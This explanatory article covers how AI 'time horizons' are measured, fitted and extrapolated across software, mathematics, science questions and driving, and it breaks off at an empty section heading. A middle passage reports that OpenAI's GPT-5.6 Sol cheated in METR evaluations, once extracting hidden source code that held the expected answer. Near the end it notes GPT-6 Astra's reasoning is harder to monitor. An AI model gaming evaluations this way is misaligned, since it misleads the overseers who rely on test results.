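# How the length of tasks AI can complete has grown outside software engineering

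## What a time horizon is and what was found for software

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a suitably skilled person needs to do the task. No system completes every task of a given length, so a time horizon is always stated with a success rate, usually 50%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 with a set of software tasks. Researchers have since applied it to other fields, including competition mathematics and driving.

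The time horizon is useful because it measures old and new AI systems on the same scale, the time tasks take humans. An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, usually of similar difficulty. Early systems fail nearly all of them and later systems pass nearly all of them, at which point the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates the best systems. The METR researcher David Rein recalled on a podcast, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), that before 2025, comparing the systems of 2017 with those of 2025 meant lining up different benchmarks and judging roughly how much harder the newer ones were.

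A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the system can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and often write code in one go. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

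### Whose time counts

METR pays people to do most of its tasks and times them. These people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate the average. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours, compared with an ordinary mean of two and a half.

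These people are new to the task. Someone who already knows the code would often be much faster, so METR advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, put a harder objection to Rein. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation, for the few people who can do it. Timing only those who succeed makes the tasks look equal, though the equation is plainly harder. Rein answered that this is partly the intention. METR wants to factor out expertise and measure something like the number of actions a task requires, because AI systems could already solve olympiad mathematics problems while still failing at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. That aim is reasonable, but human time is a weaker guide to whether an AI will manage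 a task when the difficulty lies in what one must know or see rather than in how much there is to do. Even METR's software tasks include some of this kind, such as finding a collision in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm.

### The curve behind the number

METR does not look for tasks of exactly the right length. It runs each system on tasks of many lengths and fits a logistic curve, which turns human time into a probability of success. The curve is easiest to write in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds are 0 at a 50% chance and about 1.39 at 80%. The model is then:

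log-odds of success = β × log₂(horizon ÷ human time)

When human time equals the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%, as the definition requires. The slope, β, is how much a system's log-odds of success fall each time the human time doubles. If β is large, success is nearly certain on tasks below the horizon and failure is nearly certain above it, while a small β means the chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer.

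Take a system with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. On a one-hour task the ratio is 2, its base-2 logarithm is 1, the log-odds are 0.6 and the chance of success is 65%. The rest of the curve follows in the same way:

| Human time | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
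| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

This system's 80% time horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That ratio is realistic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, implying a β between about 0.5 and 0.7. With this system's β, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds, roughly 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

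A 50% chance also combines differences between tasks with inconsistency on the same task. The time a task takes humans doesn't explain much of its difficulty for a model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the horizon METR then gave for OpenAI's GPT-5, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

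The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, it rose almost as the formula predicts. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

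### How METR built the software trend

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sets. The 66 shortest are single steps from a developer's day that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. The team wrote these to measure systems from before 2023. Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take from one minute to 30 hours. A typical HCAST task of about an hour is to work out from examples how one data format maps to another and write a script that does the conversion. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems, such as repairing a neural network with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent its inputs).

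The human baselines consist of more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded. The researchers had no timed human baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so they estimated the human time themselves.

They then ran 16 models released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times per task, and scored each run as a success or failure against a standard set by human performance. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Over that period, the horizons of the leading models grew roughly exponentially, doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the doubling time.

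Transcripts of failed runs give some idea of what improved. A GPT-4 model from 2023 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures. The later o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although it gave up too early in 16. Recovering from mistakes matters more in longer tasks because there are more chances to make them.

Two of the paper's checks help show whether the trend holds for other kinds of tasks. The researchers rated the longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test built from real problems in public software projects, horizons also grew exponentially, but doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks.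 The human times for SWE-bench Verified were annotators' estimates. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the annotators underestimated the time needed for easier tasks by more than for harder ones, which would make growth look faster than it was.

### From hours to a work week

By January 2026, the best systems failed few of the tasks in METR's existing set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. The long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days, but recent growth looked much faster, with a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

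The enlarged task set also soon became too easy to measure new models precisely. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was that wide mostly because the set had too few tasks the model could not do. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter. METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its regularization (a penalty that restrains extreme values in a fit) lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

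In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated runs in which the model cheated.

METR responded with a new set of much longer tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying reporting by The Information, says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new set also has more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon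 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), and models did markedly worse where the work called for judgment.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes | METR |
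| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | | Faisal |

The values from *Time Horizon 1.1* predate the March correction, and the last row is based on the new tasks, whose human times are mostly estimates, so "about a work week" is a rough figure. It does fit the reported pace, because going from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours to forty takes three doublings, or about eleven months at 3.6 months each. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of ten. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the faster pace held, it would reach that length around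 mid-2027.

### Level and growth rate

These measurements give both an absolute horizon and a doubling time. The absolute horizon is a length of time at one date, such as 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time measures how fast the horizon grows, and it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every human time in a task set were three times too long, every horizon would also be three times too long. The line on the logarithmic chart would move up but keep the same slope, so the doubling time would not change.

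Errors in the level of a time horizon can be large. When METR had people fix problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, one that took a contractor 40 hours would take a maintainer two to eight. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. An error as large as the typical spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant.

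Growth rates can still be wrong. A bias that grows with the length of the task changes the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced one by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data could not rule out. The choice of tasks also affects the growth rate. In the move to *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimates for the GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Growth rates are more reliable than the time horizons themselves, but a difference of a fifth between two growth rates may come only from the choice of tasks.

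### Why software left the wider question open

According to Rein, METR started with software for three reasons. The dangers it worries about most depend on skill in programming, cybersecurity and AI research. AI developers were concentrating on the same areas. And a program can check code automatically, whereas there is no simple test for whether a short story is good.

The last two reasons also limit what the result can show. If developers train hardest on software, a software horizon will overstate what the same systems can do elsewhere. Rein accepted this concern as legitimate but replied that if the training methods are general, extending them to other work may mostly take commercial effort. He left open how far the methods do generalize. Automatic scoring also excludes work whose success depends on other people or on a standard that nobody can write down as a test.

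The software trend could not show how long horizons were in other fields or how fast they were growing. If a field's horizon were a tenth of software's and grew just as fast, it would trail by a little over three doublings, which is about a year at the pace of late 2026 or nearly two years at the original pace. If it grew more slowly, the gap would keep widening. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, and its July 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths.

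## Estimating horizons from benchmarks that did not time people

The software trend rests on more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people. Few other benchmarks have similar data. A typical one has a single percentage score for each model and no measurements of how long the tasks take people. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* set out a method for estimating a rough horizon from such scores, to check whether other fields resembled software. The method relies almost entirely on scores that others had already published.

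### Finding human times

METR picked nine existing benchmarks that offered some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people and had public scores for many leading models. But some leaderboards lack the best models of the day, and many mix entries that ran on different agent software, so a gap between two models' scores may come partly from the software.

METR took human times from whatever each benchmark offered. Some benchmarks included experts' notes of how long each question took them. For others, METR used the length of a recorded demonstration, the time allowed for an exam, or a driving time calculated from distance and an assumed speed. For one set of contest mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa, who had led the original paper, timed himself and got 24 of 28 right. Where METR had only a typical time for a difficulty level, it assumed a spread around that time. For example, it treated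 a group of programming problems with a median of 20 minutes as ranging from 10 to 40 minutes, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.

Human time alone misses one kind of difficulty. If a problem takes 15 minutes but half the people who try it fail, it is harder than a 15-minute problem that everyone solves. METR therefore used a success-adjusted time where it had data on failures:

success-adjusted time = human time ÷ share of people who succeed

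This is the expected total time if people drawn at random try the problem one after another until somebody solves it. With a success rate of one half, that takes two attempts on average, so the 15-minute problem counts as 30 minutes. The adjustment partly answers Daniel Filan's objection about the differential equation. If one person in ten can solve the equation, it counts as ten times as long as a multiplication that everyone can do in the same couple of minutes.

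The result depends on the group of people chosen, since a stronger group fails less often and so gives every problem a shorter estimated time. METR adjusted the times for two mathematics benchmarks and one computer-use benchmark but not for its own software tasks, because many people had failed those tasks for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as lacking the relevant expertise or not trying hard. Software horizons may therefore be somewhat too short compared with those in the adjusted fields.

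### Allowing for lucky guesses

A model that knows nothing still answers a quarter of four-option questions correctly. METR added this chance accuracy, c, to the curve it had used for software:

chance of success = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × log₂(horizon ÷ human time))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns log-odds into a probability. Chance accuracy is zero for questions without answer options and 1/n for questions with n options. It is 1/1000 for a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

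When human time equals the horizon, σ is one half. The model's expected score on four-option questions of that length is then 62.5%, which is the 25% it would get by guessing plus half of the remaining 75%. So the horizon is the length at which a model can solve half the questions without guessing. The correction treats every unsolved question as a blind guess. A model that can rule out two of the four options will do better than that, and its estimated horizon will be slightly too long.

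### Fitting the curve to published scores

The curve has two unknowns for each model, the horizon and the slope β. With a separate score for easy, medium and hard tasks, or better still a result for every task, METR could estimate both by maximum likelihood. This means choosing the horizon and slope that make the observed results most probable. For results on individual tasks, it comes down to maximizing a sum that METR spelled out in March 2026:

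sum over tasks of S × ln(p) + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)

S is the model's observed success rate on a task, and p is the rate the curve predicts. The sum is largest when the predicted rates are closest overall to the observed ones.

Suppose a model solves 80% of a benchmark's 10-minute tasks and 40% of its 40-minute tasks, with no guessing. Its log-odds fall from 1.39 on the short tasks to −0.41 on the long ones. That is a drop of 1.79 over two doublings of human time, so β is about 0.9. Starting from 10 minutes, the log-odds reach zero after about one and a half doublings, which puts the horizon at 29 minutes. Two scores are enough to calculate β and the horizon, but checking whether the curve fits requires more.

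A single overall score can't determine both the horizon and the slope, β. A model that scores 60% might have a long horizon and a shallow slope or a shorter horizon and a steep one. METR therefore assumed that β was 0.6, roughly its average on the software tasks, and looked for the horizon at which the curve's average prediction across all the tasks equals the published score. A longer horizon always raises the predicted score, so binary search can find the answer by trying a value, checking whether the prediction is too high or too low, and halving the remaining range each time.

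In the example above, the overall score is 60% if the two groups are the same size. Assuming a β of 0.6, which is wrong by a third, gives a horizon of 33 minutes instead of 29, an error of only about a seventh.

To estimate the trend in each field, METR kept only models that had set a new record and fitted a line with bends to the logarithm of their horizons. It handled driving differently because the data there are distances between interventions.

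### What the assumed slope does to high scores

The small error in that example came from a score near 50%. With high scores the assumption matters far more, which is easiest to see on an imaginary benchmark where every task takes 20 minutes and guessing doesn't help. The horizon is then:

horizon = 20 minutes × 2^(log-odds of the score ÷ β)

A score of 60% has log-odds of 0.41. Dividing by 0.6 gives 0.68 doublings, and 20 minutes doubled 0.68 times is about 32 minutes. (On four-option questions, the same horizon would correspond to a score of 70%.) A score of 95% has log-odds of 2.94, which gives 4.9 doublings and a horizon of about 10 hours.

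| Score on 20-minute tasks | Horizon if β = 0.25 | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 60% | 1 hour | 32 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 80% | 16 hours | 1.7 hours | 45 minutes |
| 90% | 147 hours | 4.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 95% | about 1,170 hours | 10 hours | 1.8 hours |

Doubling β from 0.6 to 1.2 shortens the horizon by about a fifth at a score of 60%, but from 10 hours to under two at 95%. None of these tasks took longer than 20 minutes, so the 10-hour estimate comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. Small changes in the score also matter more at high scores. At a β of 0.6, raising the score from 50% to 52% adds two minutes to the horizon, while raising it from 95% to 97% adds more than eight hours. A few wrong entries in a benchmark's answer key could easily account for two percentage points. An estimated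 horizon is only trustworthy when it is close to the lengths of the benchmark's tasks.

A wrong β distorts the horizon's growth rate as well as its level, whereas a uniform error in human times changes only the level. If the best score on this benchmark rose from 60% to 95% in a year, the horizon would double about four times at a β of 0.6 but only twice at 1.2. If the true β were 1.2, assuming 0.6 would therefore cut the estimated doubling time from nearly six months to nearly three. METR limited this error by computing each doubling time only over the period when the trend line was within the benchmark's own range of task lengths, from the 2nd to the 98th percentile.

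### How well the shortcut worked

METR tested the method on benchmarks for which it had fuller data, using only the overall scores. On its own software tasks, the estimated horizons were within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%. Most of the discrepancy probably arose because the original analysis gives less weight to groups of similar tasks. The software test favors the method, though, because the assumed slope of 0.6 came from those same tasks, and because the tasks range from one second to many hours, so few models' horizons fall outside that range.

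The shortcut worked less well on other benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, success falls much more steeply with length than a β of 0.6 implies, so the shortcut gave OpenAI's high-scoring o4-mini a much longer horizon than the full data supported and made growth look too fast. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two trends differed because β was lower for the strongest models. In contest mathematics, the shortcut also gave faster growth than question-level results from Epoch AI, a research group, but METR attributed this to missing scores for models from early 2024.

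Even a measured β depends on accurate human times. METR assumed that a hard LiveCodeBench problem takes five times as long as an easy one. Hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long for the slope to match the one on METR's software tasks. METR thought that unlikely, but if the true ratio is greater than five, the measured slope is steeper than it should be.

Later work partly supports using a single slope. In March 2026, METR compared several ways of fitting its software results, each time leaving out one family of related tasks and predicting a model's results on it. Giving every model the same β produced the best predictions, because estimating a separate slope for each model mostly added noise. This justifies sharing a slope between models on one set of tasks, but it gives no reason to expect the same slope across different sets, and LiveCodeBench is evidence against a common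 slope across sets.

### When a stand-in doesn't track difficulty

A horizon means little if longer tasks are hardly harder for AI. METR set a minimum β of 0.25, at which doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. It left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models on it fell below that minimum, probably because such shallow slopes can produce very long horizons. At a β of 0.25, a model that scores 95% on 20-minute tasks would have a horizon of more than half a working year (see the first column of horizons in the table). METR also dropped individual models below the minimum. A model can fall below it when a benchmark saturates and the best models do about as well on its longest tasks as on its shortest.

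The length of a video turned out to be a weak stand-in of this kind, and so did the price of a freelance job. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients paid over $1 million in total. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of benchmarks and agent systems, describes them as ranging from minor bug fixes to new features worth as much as $32,000, along with management tasks in which the model picks the best of several technical proposals. Clients presumably pay more for work that takes longer, so one might expect price to roughly track hours.

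The success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with a job's price range. This surprised METR because the jobs seem to need similar skills to the tasks in HCAST and SWE-bench Verified, where longer tasks are clearly harder for models. Kwa still had no explanation in a January 2026 article for METR on the limits of time horizons. Prices may also reflect urgency, bargaining or a client's budget. If so, the hours each job takes could still predict success, but the benchmark has no timings to test this. METR advised against computing a "task value horizon" and preferred simpler measures, such as the share of the money a model would have earned. By the review's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26% of the engineering jobs and 45% of the management tasks, worth about $403,000 in total.

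METR suggested that length predicts difficulty when a longer task has more steps that must all go right. Answering a question about an hour-long film may take no more steps than answering one about a short clip. A $5,000 job may also have no more steps than a $500 one, though METR did not give that as the reason for the SWE-Lancer result.

Fithian offers a more general test, which works for any stand-in. The test is to estimate how difficult each task is for AI and plot those difficulties against the stand-in. Fithian's own estimates combine the results of every AI system that tried a task with the difficulty expected from the task's human time, though other methods would also work. As a rule of thumb, difficulty should rise by at least 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the stand-in's logarithm, the point at which the stand-in accounts for half of the variation in difficulty.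 METR's human times pass this test overall. However, the test needs results for individual tasks, so it can't be applied to the benchmarks for which METR had to assume a slope, because they lack those results.

### The picture in July 2025

METR estimated that the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, programming contests, contest mathematics and science questions, and that these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential. It called the results for individual benchmarks noisy, and many of the horizons were longer than any task in the benchmark used to estimate them. The agreement among several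 fields is therefore better evidence than any single estimate. However, all the estimates except the one for driving came from benchmarks, which people tend to build where they expect progress.

### Asking people how long a task would take

The most obvious substitute for timing people is an informed guess. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators sorted 500 software problems into four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. For GDPval, OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, experts reported times for their own tasks and reviewers then checked those times, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). METR also relies on guesses, more than its reputation for timing people suggests. By Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time,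 including most of the longest tasks.

METR checked such guesses on those of its tasks that had both an estimate made before anyone attempted them and successful timed attempts from afterwards. It found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the task's "true" length, as best the timings could show. A single timed attempt was not much better, with 80% within about a factor of three, because people differ so much in speed. The advantage of timing is that several attempts can be averaged. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of four attempts should be within a factor of about 1.7 in 80% of cases. Averaging more estimates helps less if the estimators share a bias, as the SWE-bench Verified annotators seem to have done on the easier problems.

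### Asking a language model

A language model can cheaply estimate how long tasks would take people, even when there are too many tasks to time people on. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated that the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would have taken an average of about 90 minutes each without AI.

The accuracy of these estimates is harder to establish. METR (2026) compared a language model's estimates with 34 by METR staff, mostly for coding sessions they had just carried out with AI. The model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets was 0.83. METR cites results from Anthropic on tickets from a software project tracker, where human estimates reached 0.67 and those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.46 to 0.48. The staff had not timed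 themselves doing the work without AI, so the 0.83 measures agreement with their judgment, which could itself be wrong.

The estimates are at least stable under rewording. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol were asked how long tasks would take "a skilled human professional", changing the phrase to "a human expert" moved their answers by only 3%. Fable's estimates for people were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long, so the models do distinguish between human speed and their own. Occasionally, though, they interpreted the human oddly and named the historical person who had first done the task.

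Models can give consistent time estimates that are still wrong. As a comparison for their own method in *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate times from task descriptions, with examples of known lengths in the prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, both models' estimates fell in too narrow a range and separated the longer tasks poorly. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, the models got the order roughly right but overestimated nearly all the times. The narrow range is the more serious fault when estimating a trend, because if a real hundredfold range of lengths shrinks to a tenfold one, half of the doublings disappear and growth looks half as fast.

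### Working backward from what models can solve

Liu and colleagues' own method does without human estimates for new benchmarks. It infers how long a task takes people from how often AI systems solve it, in three steps:

1. They collected successes and failures from five benchmarks, including METR's, and gave each model an ability (θ) and each task a difficulty (b) and a discrimination (a), which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. These satisfy log-odds of success = a × (θ − b).
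2. On METR's 170 original tasks, where human times were available, they fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Each added unit of difficulty meant 2.26 times as long, and the line accounted for 81% of the variation.
3. They used the same line to turn the difficulty of every other task into a human time.

A task three units harder than a 10-minute one would get an inferred time of nearly two hours. Only about half of the possible model-task pairs had results, but randomly discarding half of those results barely changed the difficulty estimates.

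The inferred times did well where they could be checked. On SWE-bench Verified, they matched the annotators' ranges much better than the language models' estimates did. On Cybench, 92% were between half and twice the time the first human team took to solve the puzzle in the original competition, though Liu and colleagues excluded every puzzle that no model had solved. They estimated that horizons had doubled about every six months, close to METR's estimate of seven, and that the leading models of late 2025 had reached about two hours. That is less than half the 5.3 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, one of those models.

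The agreement on the doubling time is weaker support than it looks, because Liu and colleagues used METR's own tasks to convert difficulty into time. A more serious problem for comparisons between fields is that the method gives each model one ability and converts that into one horizon, whatever the task. If models fail a two-minute computer errand as often as a two-hour programming task, the method would assign the errand a time of two hours. The results would then not show the gap that METR found between software and computer use. Liu and colleagues found that the best models of 2025 could do half of the tasks that take people about one to two and a half hours in software, machine-learning contests and office work alike, but much of that similarity is built into the method.

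The straight line in the second step is also doubtful between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found the curve nearly flat. Difficulty barely changes with length in that range, so a small error in difficulty produces a large error in estimated length. The most common inferred times for both SWE-bench Verified and GDPval, 4 to 15 minutes, fall within that range.

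## Competition mathematics and science exam questions

Contest mathematics suits the time-horizon method better than most fields do. Answers are easy to mark, the exam has a time limit, and the questions range from easy to very hard. But METR had no data on how long contestants spent on each question. Its human times for mathematics come almost entirely from one person, Thomas Kwa, who had competed in these contests at school.

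### Setting a time for a contest question

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives strong high-school students three hours for 15 questions, which get harder as the exam goes on. METR used scores that Epoch AI had collected on a mock version. For the human times, Kwa estimated how long a contestant should set aside for each question. He assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, with the rest spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. If the times add up to the full three hours, the shortest is just under 5 minutes and the longest about 24.

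Contestants fail the last questions far more often than the first, so METR used success-adjusted times, which divide the time a question takes by the chance of solving it. Kwa considered a contestant who gets about 10 questions right, roughly the level of the top 250 in the US. Using a statistical model of question difficulty, he estimated that this person would solve the first question 98% of the time and the last one 10% of the time. A hard question that takes 20 minutes and has a 10% success rate counts as 200 minutes (20 ÷ 0.10), which is longer than the exam.

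METR chose this contestant to roughly match the people behind its other human times, and noted that top scorers would have had shorter times. The choice affects the horizon's growth rate as well as its level. The table below compares Kwa's contestant with an imaginary stronger one, who always solves a 5-minute easy question and solves a 20-minute hard one half the time. The last column is based on the assumption that AI systems took 16 months to go from a horizon equal to the length of the easy question to one equal to the length of the hard question.

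| Reference contestant | Easy question counts as | Hard question counts as | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for failures | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 8 months |
| Scores about 10 (98% and 10% success) | 5.1 minutes | 200 minutes | 3 months |
| Stronger (100% and 50% success) | 5 minutes | 40 minutes | 5.3 months |

With the stronger contestant, the final horizon is 40 minutes instead of 200 and growth looks much slower, even though the AI systems have solved the same questions. METR did not adjust its software tasks for human failures, so the adjustment may be part of the reason the horizon appears to grow faster in mathematics than in software.

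METR's second source of contest problems was MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems at five levels of difficulty. Kwa timed himself solving problems without a calculator until he had four examples at each level, then divided the times at each level by his success rate there. He made so few attempts per level that one mistake in five attempts would make every problem at that level count as 25% longer. METR also lacked results for individual MATH questions, so it had to assume the slope.

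OpenAI's researchers have used a different measure, the time that top humans need. In a 2025 announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one of them, Alexander Wei, estimated this at about 0.1 minutes for a problem from GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems), 1 minute for MATH, 10 for the AIME and 100 for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The last two figures are close to the length of each exam divided by its number of questions, which is how a member of the team explained them to Scientific American. Wei's scale counts every AIME question as about 10 minutes, while METR's method counts the last question on the exam as nearly four hours.

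### The 2025 estimates

In METR's July 2025 comparison, contest mathematics was one of the fields with horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. The horizon on the mock AIME doubled about every three months, which is a sixteenfold increase in a year. The increase for software is eightfold, at the four-month doubling time METR gave for the period since 2024.

The AIME trend has two advantages over many of METR's others. Epoch AI had results for each question, so METR could measure the slope, and the slope was about the same for weak and strong models. Its main weakness is the questions' limited range. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* placed problems from the AIME and similar contests between 2 and 6 on a ten-point scale, where 10 is the hardest problem ever set in a high-school competition. Even with METR's adjustment, no question counts as taking much more than four hours,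 so the AIME can't measure horizons far beyond that.

### How the link to human time fades

METR had better data on human times for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, than for the AIME. Two experts noted how long each question took them, and METR used the average. GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, appeared to succeed much less often on questions that took the experts longer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of early 2025, the link between the experts' times and success was weak. METR cautioned that the data were noisy, because the benchmark has few questions and the time they take doesn't vary much, but it saw the link generally weaken as models' scores neared the maximum.

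This is expected near saturation, because a model with a very high score has only a few failures left, and these may have little to do with length. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong. A model that knows every answer will then score 95% on both five-minute and hour-long questions. The fitted slope is zero and the curve never falls to 50%, so the model has no measurable horizon. METR raised the possibility that such errors affected the result for OpenAI's o3-mini, which had a long horizon on GPQA Diamond but a very shallow slope, and proposed a further analysis to check.

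GPQA no longer separates the best models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* described it as "clearly saturated". In the comparison published with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that September, all six models, from three companies, scored between 92.6% and 96%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, scored higher than all three Anthropic models.

### Answering without written reasoning

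Recent models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a mathematics problem. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measured how well models do without it by giving them competition problems and making them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every nine months.

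Greenblatt's human times are Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a median AIME participant would need, so his horizon is only roughly comparable with METR's. The gap is still large. The bottom of METR's range, 50 minutes, is 14 times Greenblatt's horizon, even though METR measured older models. The growth rates also differ greatly. A horizon that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold in a year, compared with sixteenfold on the mock AIME.

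The most likely explanation is that much of the recent growth in mathematics came from models learning to use long written reasoning, which lets them break a problem into steps short enough to manage. Their ability to work things out without writing out steps has improved more slowly, but it may still be improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps, and gives this as one reason the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

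### Contests become too easy

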